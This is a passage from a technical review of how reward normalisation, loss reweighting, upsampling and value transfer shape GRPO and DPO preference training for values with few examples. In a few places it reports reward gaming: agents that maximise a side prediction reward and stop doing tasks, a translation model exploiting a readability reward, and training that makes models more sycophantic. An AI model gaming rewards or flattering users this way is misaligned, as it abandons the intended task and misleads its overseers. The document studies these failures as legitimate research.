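| DeepSeek-R1-7B, accuracy on AIME | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME responses over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

The gains are consistent but modest, and GRPO did not silence either reward in these tests. On AIME, a hard mathematics contest, both methods left the 7B model less accurate than before. With either method, the 1.5B model learned to keep its responses short within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference in the 7B model. Rewarding short responses only if they were also correct helped more. With separate normalisation, this raised AIME accuracy to 57.7%, while 12.3% of responses exceeded the length limit. An easy reward can therefore outweigh a harder one even when both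 have the same scale.

An independent comparison found less benefit from separate normalisation. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained coding models of four sizes on seven rewards. Separate normalisation came within 0.2 points of GRPO's average score at three sizes and beat it by 1.6 points at the largest, 7B. Their own method scored highest at every size, although it changes only the overall scale of a group's advantages, not the balance between rewards. So unequal reward scales were probably not the main obstacle in that task.

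Normalising each reward separately corrects for differences in scale but not for how rarely a value comes up. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that separate normalisation in effect divides each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation on each prompt, and that a reward which is constant within a group contributes nothing. They also note that a pass/fail reward in a group of four has a standard deviation of 0.50 or 0.58 unless it is constant, so dividing by it changes little. A rare pass/fail value would therefore gain almost nothing from separate normalisation.

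Normalising over the whole batch could do more for such a value. Suppose that on 5% of prompts half the responses fail, and that none fail on the rest. The standard deviation over the batch is then about 0.16, compared with roughly 0.5 within a relevant group. Dividing by the smaller number would make the value count about three times as much on the prompts where it matters. Olaleye and colleagues use batch-level normalisation in their method, but they combine it with a correction for correlated rewards and did not test a rare value.

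### When normalisation amplifies noise

A reward with a small standard deviation shouldn't always get more weight. The responses may be equally good, with scores that differ only because the reward model is imprecise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models each score as true quality plus noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 within a group, noise makes up 1% of the variance, but if that standard deviation is only 0.01, noise makes up 96%. GRPO rescales the scores in both groups to the same spread, so the second group has as much influence on the policy as the first. Similarly, a bound in *RAGEN-2* (2026) implies that, other things equal, the minimum error in a prompt's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to its reward variance.

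Li and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a learned quality reward. When they left out the division by the standard deviation, the model's win rate rose from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing prompts. Doing so made little difference on mathematics, where the reward was an exact measure of whether an answer was right. These comparisons used a single reward, but the same problem applies to each reward that a developer normalises separately.

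Normalising each reward separately could be especially harmful for a sparse value. A learned reward model will rarely give four recipes exactly the same harmlessness score, even if all four are harmless. Separate normalisation would enlarge these meaningless differences to the same size as real ones. If harmlessness is at stake on 5% of prompts, the other 95% would add noise to the harmlessness signal.

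When Liu and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation in their tool-calling experiment, the 1.5B model never learned the required format (0% correct). The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. Ordinary GRPO would have enlarged small differences in format whenever all the responses were equally correct, which may be why the model learned the format with that method.

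The same enlargement can also ruin training. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) describes agents that carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation. They got a reward of 10 for success and a very small one for predicting their next observation. When every attempt in a group failed, most of the remaining variation came from the prediction reward, and GRPO scaled it up to full size. The agents learned to predict almost perfectly and stopped completing tasks. Cutting the prediction reward's weight from 0.1 to 0.01 didn't help, because the division cancelled the weight. Without the division, the agents did about as well as those with no prediction reward. Separate normalisation should be less vulnerable, since it applies the weights after dividing.

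Using a fixed scale for each reward avoids much of this problem. Ichihara and colleagues measured each reward's mean and standard deviation in advance and used them throughout training. The translation model no longer exploited the readability reward, and results were only slightly worse than when normalising within each group. They warn that reward scales can differ between kinds of text, which can make training unstable.

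### Giving rare domains more weight

A developer can also increase the weight of whole groups of responses according to how rare their prompts are. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, first measured how much a domain's results suffer when its prompts are rare. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on 4,000 prompts from four domains: mathematics, factual questions, reasoning questions and the sentiment of film reviews. In one run, each domain had a quarter of the prompts. In each of the others, one domain had 75% and the rest had about 8.3% each. The last column below gives each domain's average over the three runs in which another domain had 75%.

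| Test | Domain has 75% | Domain has 25% | Domain has about 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 59.0% | 57.9% | 56.1% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 24.4% | 23.8% | 23.1% |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 16.6% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| ARC (reasoning) | 48.3% | 47.4% | 46.2% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 90.9% | 89.6% | 88.7% |

On every test, accuracy fell as a domain's share of the data shrank, but only by about one to three points between the largest and smallest shares. The experiment varies shares directly, but 8.3% of the data was only about 330 prompts, so the drop could come from either a low weight or a lack of examples. The domains are also tasks with exact answers, which are less likely to conflict than values are.

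DISCO, their correction, multiplies the rewards in a group by two weights. The domain weight is $\log(1 + 1/p)$, where $p$ is the domain's share of the prompts. It is 0.85 for a domain with 75% of the prompts and 2.57 for one with 8.3%, which cuts the larger domain's ninefold advantage to about threefold. The difficulty weight is roughly one divided by the share of correct responses in the group, so a prompt the policy gets right in one of four attempts has three times the weight of one it gets right in three of four. DISCO then subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because dividing would cancel both weights.

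Across the four uneven mixtures, DISCO had the best average accuracy on five of six models. The largest gain over GRPO was on Qwen3-0.6B, from 36.5% to 40.9%. When factual questions dominated that model's training, its accuracy on film reviews was 57.9% with GRPO and 82.6% with DISCO. However, the domain weight may not explain these gains. In separate tests on three other models, adding the domain weight alone changed GRPO's average by −0.3, 0.0 and +0.7 points, while adding both weights changed it by +1.6, −0.1 and +1.7. Neither weight helps in a group where every response gets the same reward.

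### Separate baselines for groups of people

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues at Apple, 2026) introduces Personalized GRPO, a method for groups of people with different preferences. It keeps a running mean $\mu_p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$ of all past rewards for each preference group $p$, and a response's advantage is $(R - \mu_p)/\sigma_p$. If a group is hard to please and its rewards average 0.3, a response that scores 0.5 has a positive advantage, even if all the other responses to that prompt also scored 0.5. Standard GRPO would learn nothing from those responses.

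This can recover information when responses score the same by chance, but not when the value is irrelevant to the prompt, because every possible response would score the same. It also doesn't make prompts from a small group more frequent, as upsampling would.

Wang and colleagues grouped users of a film site into clusters and trained Qwen3-8B to predict which film each user would watch next. Accuracy rose from 71.9% with GRPO to 75.7% with Personalized GRPO, and the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served clusters narrowed from 12.5 to 11.3 points. Variational Preference Learning, which infers users' preferences, reached 75.3% but widened the gap to 23.2 points. Personalized GRPO also improved most measures of similarity to reference texts when models wrote reviews and music descriptions.

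The researchers did not vary one cluster's share of the data while holding the others fixed, so the results don't show how a minority would fare as its share shrank. When they assigned users to clusters at random, the gain disappeared. To use the method for values, developers would similarly need to know which value each prompt involves, and most preference datasets don't record that.

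## The view that sparse values lack information, and what reweighting can do

Giving a value more weight when its share of the data is too small changes how strongly its preference pairs move the policy, but doesn't add any information to them. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 preference pairs involve users in crisis, and that nearly all of these users are upset about a break-up or an exam and none has an eating disorder. If a developer makes each of the 500 pairs count ten times as much, the policy still won't have been trained on a good response to someone with an eating disorder. The extra weight also amplifies labeling errors. If a tenth of the 500 labels are wrong, those 50 labels will carry as much weight as 500 ordinary ones.

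On this view, a sparse value does badly mainly because its few pairs contain too little information. This fits well with the movie-review experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues, where a small group did worse even though its size had no direct weight. Reweighting can help only if the pairs contain information that ordinary pooled training leaves unused. Whether any is left unused depends on how long training lasts and whether the policy can fit all the data at once.

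### Upweighting and upsampling

Developers can raise a sparse value's weight by upweighting, which multiplies the loss on its pairs, or by upsampling, which draws those pairs more often. To give the 500 crisis pairs half of the total weight, a developer could multiply their loss by 10 and the loss on the other 9,500 pairs by about 0.53. Or the developer could leave the loss unchanged and draw half of all training examples from the 500. The average update is the same either way, but individual updates are very different.

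| Over 10,000 draws, in batches of 64 | Pooled training | Upweighting | Balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis pairs' share of the total weight | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Crisis pairs in an average batch | 3.2 | 3.2 | 32 |
| Batches with no crisis pair | 4% | 4% | Almost none |
| Times each crisis pair appears | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Times each other pair appears | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |

If crisis pairs make up 5% of the data, a batch of 64 has about a 4% chance ($0.95^{64}$) of containing none. If they make up 1%, the chance is 53%. Upweighting doesn't change these chances. At a 5% share, the sparse value's gradient is still estimated from about three pairs, and upweighting multiplies both the estimate and its random error by ten. Balanced sampling averages over 32 crisis pairs, which cuts the random error in that estimate to about a third.

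A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much upweighting costs overall. If examples have weights $w_i$, their weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

examples. Here that comes to 1,900, so the weighted dataset of 10,000 pairs gives gradient estimates as noisy as those from a fifth as many unweighted pairs.

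Balanced sampling has a different drawback, which is repetition. The policy trains on each crisis pair ten times in what would normally be one pass over the data. If the draws are random, it misses about 59% of the other pairs during that pass.

*Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that upweighting and upsampling are equivalent when every update uses the whole dataset. When updates use random samples, upweighting has at least as much variance as upsampling, and the gap widens as the target proportions move further from the natural ones. The paper controls the amount of upsampling with a temperature $\tau$, which makes the chance of drawing from a dataset of size $n_i$ proportional to $n_i^{1/\tau}$. At $\tau = 1$, the proportions are the natural ones. At $\tau = 5$, the smaller of two datasets, with a 5% share, would supply about 36% of the draws.

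They tested this on translation from English, pairing Romanian (600,000 examples) with either Czech or French (at least 40 million). With Czech, the variance of the gradient's length between batches was 2.25 with upweighting and 0.62 with upsampling. Upsampling also lowered the Romanian loss faster at every temperature they tried. With enough training, the two methods reached the same loss.

The faster method also overfitted sooner. When Li and colleagues paired Romanian with French at temperatures of 3 and 5, the model began to overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French. They proposed Cooldown, which upsamples heavily at first and later returns to the natural proportions. In a test with eight languages, they used a temperature of 5 for the first 30,000 steps and 1 for the next 30,000. Compared with training on the natural proportions, Cooldown raised scores for the languages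 with the least data by 3.1 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, and lowered scores for the languages with the most data by 0.2. Compared with a constant temperature of 5, it scored about the same on the languages with the least data and 1.5 points higher on those with the most.

Training at natural proportions had therefore left some of the information in the Romanian data unused, and upsampling helped the model learn it sooner. This benefit ended when the model began to overfit. A value with 500 preference pairs has less than a thousandth as many examples as Romanian had, although preference training is also much shorter.

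### Why the effect of weights can fade

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights can stop mattering if training goes on long enough. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes over the data there was no clear relationship. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, where each model's label was the majority vote of nine runs. Among models with the same weights and different random starting points, 78% agreed.

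This happens because the training data are separable, which means that the network can classify every training example correctly. Let $z$ be the network's score for the correct answer, so that the logistic loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$. When $z$ is large, the loss is close to $e^{-z}$. Multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \log w)}$$

Giving an example a weight of 10 has the same effect as lowering its score by $\log 10$, or 2.3. On separable data the loss has no minimum, because the network can always reduce it by making every score larger. As the scores grow, the difference of 2.3 matters less. In simple models, training gradually approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. That boundary depends on which examples are in the dataset, not on their weights.

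In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) worked out how fast this happens in a linear model. After $t$ steps, the bound on the distance from the final boundary shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, so slowly that halving the bound reached after 1,000 steps takes a million steps. In the meantime, good weights can bring the model closer to the final boundary, and the best ones favour the examples nearest to it.

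They also showed that weights have a permanent effect on any part of the data that the model can't separate, such as contradictory verdicts on a single comparison. With the earlier split of 95% to 5%, giving the two sides equal weight moves the best reward difference from 2.94 to zero, so the policy has no learned preference between the two responses. Longer training won't undo that, but the policy still can't learn when to choose each response, because the prompt doesn't contain that information.

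If contradictory labels are spread over different prompts, a large network can memorise them. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in their image data, and the importance weights still made little difference to the final model.

Removing examples did have a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton discarded some of the images of one animal, the trained models favoured the other, and giving the remaining images more weight didn't restore the balance. This is strong evidence for the information view, since the models' final behaviour depended on which examples they were trained on and hardly at all on the examples' weights.

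Research on accuracy for minority groups has found something similar. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier work in which discarding majority examples reduced errors on minority groups far more than upweighting the minority did. The paper also proves that discarding helps the minority in a simplified model with more parameters than examples. Discarding majority examples adds no information about the minority, but it removes some of the information that pulls the model towards the majority. In the crisis-pairs example, this would mean discarding 9,000 of the 10,000 pairs, which is hard to justify unless the other values conflict with the sparse one.

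Weights do help if training stops early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network to recognise four handwritten digits, using 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, it had made balanced progress on all these distinctions by step 70.

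To explain this, they analysed a two-layer linear model with a squared loss. If each common class has $R$ times as many examples as each rare class, the model learns to distinguish the rare classes last, and this takes $\sqrt{R}$ times as long as learning to distinguish the common ones. At a ratio of 19 to 1, that is about 4.4 times as long. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency, which are milder than the usual correction, reduce this to 1.18 times and keep it below 1.42 however uneven the data are. The weighted and unweighted models reach the same final solution.

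### When weights need help

Between the extremes of unlimited data and a network that can fit everything, weighting can work but may need to be much stronger than the proportions suggest. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied models in which only the last layer is retrained. They assumed two classes of normally distributed data and a squared loss. Let $q$ be the rare class's share and let $\delta$ be the number of features divided by the number of examples. The weight that makes the two classes' error rates equal is then

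$$\rho = \frac{1-q}{q} + \Big(\frac{1-q}{q} - 1\Big)\frac{\delta}{2q - \delta}$$

The first term is the usual correction, which is 19 when the rare class is 5% of the examples. With 500 features and 10,000 examples, the second term adds 18, so the rare class needs a weight of 37. The formula works only if $\delta$ is less than $2q$, meaning there must be more than half as many rare examples as features. With 500 rare examples and 1,000 or more features, the rare class does worse at any finite weight.

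That condition makes the information view precise, at least in this simple model. Weighting can correct for a small share of the data, but only if that share contains at least a certain number of examples, and the size of the share doesn't determine that number. In this model, weighting also gave lower error than discarding majority examples, the opposite of the finding for networks that can fit all their data.

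When a model can separate the data, researchers have had more success with losses that change the required margin. One way is to multiply the score inside the loss, so that a rare example has the loss $-\log\sigma(z/2)$ instead of $-\log\sigma(z)$. The model must then make the score twice as large to reach the same loss. This ratio stays the same as the scores grow, whereas the fixed difference of 2.3 produced by a weight of 10 becomes small relative to the scores. Stromberg and colleagues cite evidence that such losses improve accuracy on rare classes where ordinary weights have no effect. Zhao and Thrampoulidis note that adding ordinary weights can improve these losses further by speeding up early learning.

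### What this implies for DPO

All these studies trained classifiers or simple regression models, so extending their results to preference fine-tuning is an inference. But DPO uses the same logistic loss, with $z = \beta m$. If every prompt has just one verdict, a large policy can usually order all its training pairs correctly. The loss then has no minimum, and with enough training, weights should lose much of their effect on DPO too.

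But preference training often lasts only one to three epochs (passes over the data). In another of Byrd and Lipton's experiments, which trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. Researchers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. With $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 10 corresponds to a difference of 23 in the margin, which is large for a short run because a pair has already lost most of its effect on the policy at a margin of 20.

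In the simple model of DPO used earlier, a value with 5% of the pairs took 19 times as long to learn as one with 95%. With equal weights, each value takes 1.9 times as long as the common value took in pooled training. Upweighting should therefore help considerably when the only problem is that a value is learned slowly. But the model covers only progress on the training pairs, and the policy may have learned very little about new prompts.

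Repetition is probably the greater danger. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained its reward models on preference pairs for only one epoch because such models tend to overfit after that. With balanced sampling, 10,000 draws would amount to about half an epoch on the common value's pairs and ten epochs on the crisis pairs. DPO limits the damage somewhat, since each pair moves the policy less as its margin grows. Upweighting avoids repetition but makes one very large update from each pair while the DPO factor is still near one half. Moderate upsampling early in the run, as in Cooldown, looks like a reasonable compromise, although Li and colleagues did not test it on preference data.

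A margin-based version of DPO would be easy to write because the loss depends on $\beta m$. Halving $\beta$ for the sparse value's pairs would double the margin they need to reach the same loss. It would also halve those pairs' effect at the start of training, so a developer would probably have to give them a higher weight too. Even then, a larger margin on 500 training pairs might not improve behaviour on new prompts. In the image experiments, a single boundary separates cats from dogs, so moving it away from one class directly helps that class. Two values that govern different prompts may have no such boundary between them.

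Weights can have a lasting effect in DPO when the policy isn't flexible enough to fit all the preferences. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has only one parameter, $\theta$, and chooses the responses with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Making the first response more likely therefore makes the best response, the second, less likely.

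| Comparisons of responses 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 1 | Probabilities after DPO | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 5, 5, 50 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.895 |

Before training, the policy chose each response a third of the time, for an average reward of 1. DPO raised this average when the comparisons were balanced. When most comparisons were between the first and third responses, DPO made the best response the least likely and lowered the average reward. Weighting the three kinds of comparison equally would return the pooled loss to the balanced case, because ten comparisons of the best response were enough to establish that it is better. AuxDPO, the method the paper proposes, kept the correct order even with the uneven counts. This problem is more likely when developers train only a small part of a language model, because the full model has billions of parameters.

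### Weights that follow the loss

Fixed weights correct for how many pairs a value has, but some values also take more training than others. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey, 2025) studies robots that learn several behaviours from human demonstrations. It shows that training weights each behaviour by its share of the data, much as pooled preference training does with values. It also finds that equal weights are not always right, because the best balance depends on how hard each behaviour is to learn and how accurately the robot needs to perform it.

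Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) adjusts the weights during training, according to the losses. It aims to make the highest per-value loss as low as possible. Each value has a weight $c_v$, and after every step the method multiplies each weight by an amount that grows with that value's loss, then rescales the weights to sum to one:

$$c_v \leftarrow \frac{c_v\,e^{\eta \mathcal{L}_v}}{\sum_u c_u\,e^{\eta \mathcal{L}_u}}$$

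The policy then takes a step on the weighted sum of the losses. The constant $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. Suppose $\eta = 0.1$ and two values start with equal weights, with losses that stay at 0.69 and 0.30. After one step, the higher-loss value has 51% of the weight, and after 50 steps it has about 88%. Small differences in loss add up over many steps, so a value whose loss stays higher eventually gets most of the weight.

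*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to DPO for groups of people with different preferences. Its algorithm draws pairs in their natural proportions and divides each pair's loss by its group's share of the data. For a group with 5% of the data, this multiplies the loss on each pair by 20, and the adaptive weight then changes it further. The prompt also states which group the preference comes from, so when groups disagree, the policy doesn't have to fit contradictory labels for the same prompt.

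In simulations with two groups and 300 preference pairs, they compared the adaptive method with ordinary DPO and with a version of DPO that weights each group by the inverse of its size. When the groups differed only in size, inverse-size weights gave much of the adaptive method's benefit. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, those weights had no effect, and the adaptive method had lower loss for the worse-off group. Its advantage was clearest when the groups differed in both size and difficulty. The simulations directly varied how much data a group had, but the policy was a small linear model with eight possible responses.

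Ramesh and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a related method with a squared loss. The adaptive weights improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap in loss between countries. Two countries were already behind after the initial supervised training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt, with 570 questions, and Japan, with 712, the most of the five. China did better with only 309. In that case the adaptive weights were mostly correcting for difficulty, and a rule that gave more weight to countries with fewer pairs would have given Japan the least.

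There is less evidence for values. Vári-Kakas and colleagues included Group DRO in their UltraFeedback experiment. On honesty, Gemma 2B won 29.4% of comparisons when tuned with Group DRO and 28.9% when tuned with equal weights, and Group DRO was the only method that significantly improved on the untuned model. On the other three criteria, it scored slightly below equal weights. The four values overlapped and already had plenty of feedback, so there was little for Group DRO to correct. Ramesh and colleagues likewise expect no great advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

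Like other rules that give more weight to high losses, Group DRO upweights a value whether its loss is high because the value was neglected or because the loss can't be reduced. Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 on one value, and the policy has already reached the lowest possible loss on it, 0.67. Its loss on a second value is 0.30 and could still fall. With $\eta = 0.1$, the first value would have about 98% of the weight after 100 more steps, and the policy would largely stop learning the second.

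A small dataset can produce the opposite error. If the policy memorises the 500 pairs for a sparse value, their training loss falls close to zero, and Group DRO reduces their weight even if the policy still handles new prompts badly. Measuring the loss on held-out pairs would reveal the problem, but a sparse value has few pairs to hold out. With 100 held-out pairs, a measured accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the true accuracy could easily be 55% or 65%.

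One way to avoid giving weight to noise is to weight each value only by how far its loss is above the best the model could achieve. The unlearnable value in the example would then get little weight, since its loss is already as low as it can be. Some methods estimate these best losses by training a reference model on the original data. Parekh and colleagues note that this reference can be poor when some of the demonstrations are bad, and they propose repeatedly estimating the best achievable performance on each behaviour during training. Any such estimate for a sparse value comes from the same few pairs, so the estimates will be least reliable for the values that most need the correction.

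### Tests on preference data

Corrado and colleagues made the most direct comparison of pooled and equal weights in preference training, combining two datasets at a time. With UltraFeedback, for helpfulness, and SafeRLHF, for harmlessness, pooled training did markedly worse than equal weights on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test. Equal weights did about as well as both versions of the team's adaptive method. In this case the data contained enough information, but training on it in its natural proportions kept the model from using it well.

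Equal weights helped much less with a mixture of general chat and coding data. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MBPP and HumanEval are programming tests.

| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval | MBPP | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 8.6% | 49.9% | 50.5% | 36.1% |
| Chat data only | 43.4% | 16.1% | 44.6% | 50.6% | 38.7% |
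| Coding data only | 35.9% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 57.3% | 38.8% |
| Both, pooled | 39.7% | 15.2% | 37.8% | 47.8% | 35.1% |
| Both, equal weights | 42.5% | 11.2% | 36.3% | 51.8% | 35.5% |

Equal weights raised the scores on one chat test and one coding test and lowered them on the other two. With or without equal weights, the jointly trained model did worse on MBPP than a model trained on no coding preferences. A lack of information in the coding data can't explain this, because training on that data alone raised the score. The small effect of equal weights suggests that the unequal shares of chat and coding data weren't the main problem either. Interference between the two kinds of data is a more likely cause.

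In *RLBFF*, Wang and colleagues tested a different kind of balance, between "yes" and "no" labels. They extracted statements about whether a response satisfied a principle, such as clarity or accuracy, from written human feedback. They then trained a reward model to answer "yes" or "no" for a given response and principle. About 65% of the labels were "yes". To see whether this imbalance mattered, they randomly discarded labels until every principle had equal numbers of each answer, which left about 16,000 examples, slightly under half of the original set.

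Balancing didn't help. The score on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, fell from 83.6 to 81.5, with the largest drop in its chat section, from 85.3 to 80.4. The score on JudgeBench, a second test, stayed at 76.3. Wang and colleagues concluded that the mild imbalance did no substantial harm. Losing half the data may also have hidden a small benefit from balancing.

The experiment balanced the answers within each principle, so common principles remained far more common than rare ones. The full dataset had about 33,000 labels for 1,414 principles, an average of 23 each, and a few principles, such as clarity and accuracy, appeared much more often than the rest. Balancing may have made rare principles rarer, because a principle with only "yes" labels would have lost all of them. The result is a reason to be cautious about balancing a dataset by deleting labels, but the experiment didn't test whether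 upweighting helps a sparse value.

Such a test would start with a fixed set of pairs for one value, perhaps 500 among 10,000, and train several policies that differ only in the weight on those pairs. A second group of policies would train on 5,000 different pairs for the same value, each with a tenth of the weight, to keep the value's total weight the same. Any improvement in behaviour on new prompts would then have to come from the information in the extra pairs. Corrado and colleagues compared weights on large datasets, and Ramesh and colleagues varied the sizes of simulated groups, but neither separated a value's weight from its number of examples in this way.

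## The view that a little well-chosen feedback is enough

Before preference training begins, a language model has been trained on many examples of honest, careful and considerate writing. A few hundred preference pairs may therefore be enough to bring out a behaviour the model can already produce. Pairs about other values may also teach part of what a value with little feedback requires. If so, a value with a small share of the data need not be neglected, and developers would do better to choose good examples than to give every value an equal share.

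### What training on one value does to the others

In their October 2026 study of values from Anthropic's constitution, Liu and colleagues measured how training on one value changes a model's behaviour on others. They first taught four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to follow instructions, using data that involved none of the values. They then ran DPO separately for each of the 49 values with enough public preference pairs, and tested every resulting model on all 66 values.

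The test has 11,188 scenarios in which two values call for different actions. In one, a gardener with no time for research demands a yes or no on whether to prune the roses before a frost. The model can answer with confidence or admit that it depends on local conditions. A judge model scores how well the response follows a given value, and the average over all scenarios involving that value is the model's adherence to it. If training on value $u$ changes adherence to value $v$ from $a$ to $a'$, the entry in the generalization matrix is

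$$G(u,v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

An increase from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a score of 0.2, because training closed a fifth of the remaining gap. A score of −1 means the model no longer follows the value at all.

With DPO on Qwen-3-8B, the average effect on the value being trained was 0.33. The average size of the effect on another value, whether positive or negative, was 0.18, more than half as large. In the worst case, training on one value removed 79% of the model's adherence to another. Some of this harm is built into the test, because each scenario makes the model choose between two values, so a gain for one mostly means a loss for another. The matrix is therefore better evidence about which values rise and fall together than about whether a model could satisfy them all.

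Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training on some values harmed others. In one, training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them more sycophantic and considerably less accurate. In another, training on a variety of beneficial values made models more inclined to validate whatever users said. Training can also help other values. Liu and colleagues cite work in which training on specific positive traits improved behaviour across many evaluations, and Bhandari and colleagues found that instruction-following pairs from UltraFeedback taught honesty about as well as honesty pairs did.

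A developer with few pairs for a value would like to know in advance which other values will help it. Liu and colleagues tried to predict this from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For each value, they had the base model write responses that supported the value and responses that opposed it, then subtracted the average activations of one set from those of the other to get a vector. They used the cosine between two values' vectors as the prediction. Across the four models and two training methods, its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.45. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05, so developers can't tell from the wording of a specification which values will support each other.

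A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in ranks. That is enough to suggest which other values' data might help, but not to justify collecting no data for a value. Measuring transfer directly may be more useful. Under DPO, the pattern of effects was nearly the same in all four models, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between them, so a developer could measure transfer on a small model and apply the results to a larger one. Both models would need the same training method, because the correlations between DPO and supervised fine-tuning were only 0.58 to 0.69.

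Liu and colleagues also trained 64 models on six values each. They then gave each model a conversation containing a response that violated one of its values, presented as the model's own, and asked it to continue. Models trained on values with similar activation vectors were more likely to return to the intended behaviour (correlation 0.43). Training on similar values together may therefore make each value more robust as well as easier to learn.

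These experiments gave every value the same number of pairs, so they don't test neglect directly, but they show that transfer is large enough to matter. If a sparse value has 5% of the pairs and the gradients are of equal length, the common value's pairs improve the model on the sparse value more than its own pairs do once the cosine between the two values' gradients exceeds about 0.05.

### When two values improve together

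Tsoi and Dönmez examined when a single policy can improve on two values at once. They used multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), which trains on helpfulness pairs and brings in the second value through a separate reward model. Let $m$ be the policy's margin on a pair, and let $m_2$ be the second reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the other one. MODPO minimises $-\log\sigma(z)$, where

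$$z = \frac{1}{w}\big(\beta m - (1-w)\,m_2\big)$$

and $w$ is the weight on helpfulness. If the more helpful response is also better on the second value, the policy needs a larger margin to reach the same loss. If it is worse on the second value, a smaller margin will do.

Before training, they measured how often the two values in each combination disagreed about a pair (the conflict rate) and how strongly the two values' scores correlated on responses written by the starting model. If the correlation is high and the conflict rate is low, one policy should be able to improve on both values.

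| Dataset and second value | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both values improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, correctness | 0.98 | 2.7% | All |
| HelpSteer, coherence | 0.91 | 6.7% | All |
| HelpSteer, complexity | 0.10 | 20.2% | Two of five |
| HelpSteer, verbosity | −0.16 | 22.6% | Only 0.9 |
| HelpSteer, brevity | 0.16 | 77.4% | None |
| UltraFeedback, instruction-following | 0.88 | 16.4% | None |
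| UltraFeedback, honesty | 0.85 | 18.1% | None |
| UltraFeedback, truthfulness | 0.81 | 19.2% | None |

On HelpSteer, the measurements predicted the results well. Correctness and coherence improved along with helpfulness at every weight. Even with a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, the helpfulness score rose from 0.62 to 0.70 while correctness rose from 0.64 to 0.71. A value with a small weight can therefore gain a lot if the other value favours the same responses. The study varied the weights but not the amount of data, so it doesn't show how a value with few labels would fare.

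On UltraFeedback, the same measurements failed to predict the outcome. The values appeared compatible, but at every weight the second value ended up below its starting score. The trained models' responses had become long and repetitive. They ran up to about 970 words, and in the worst cases more than 95% of them repeated a four-word sequence. Tsoi and Dönmez then generated new responses from the same models with a penalty on repetition. The UltraFeedback models' responses became 59% shorter on average, and their scores on both values rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The HelpSteer models' responses became about half as long, but their scores barely changed.

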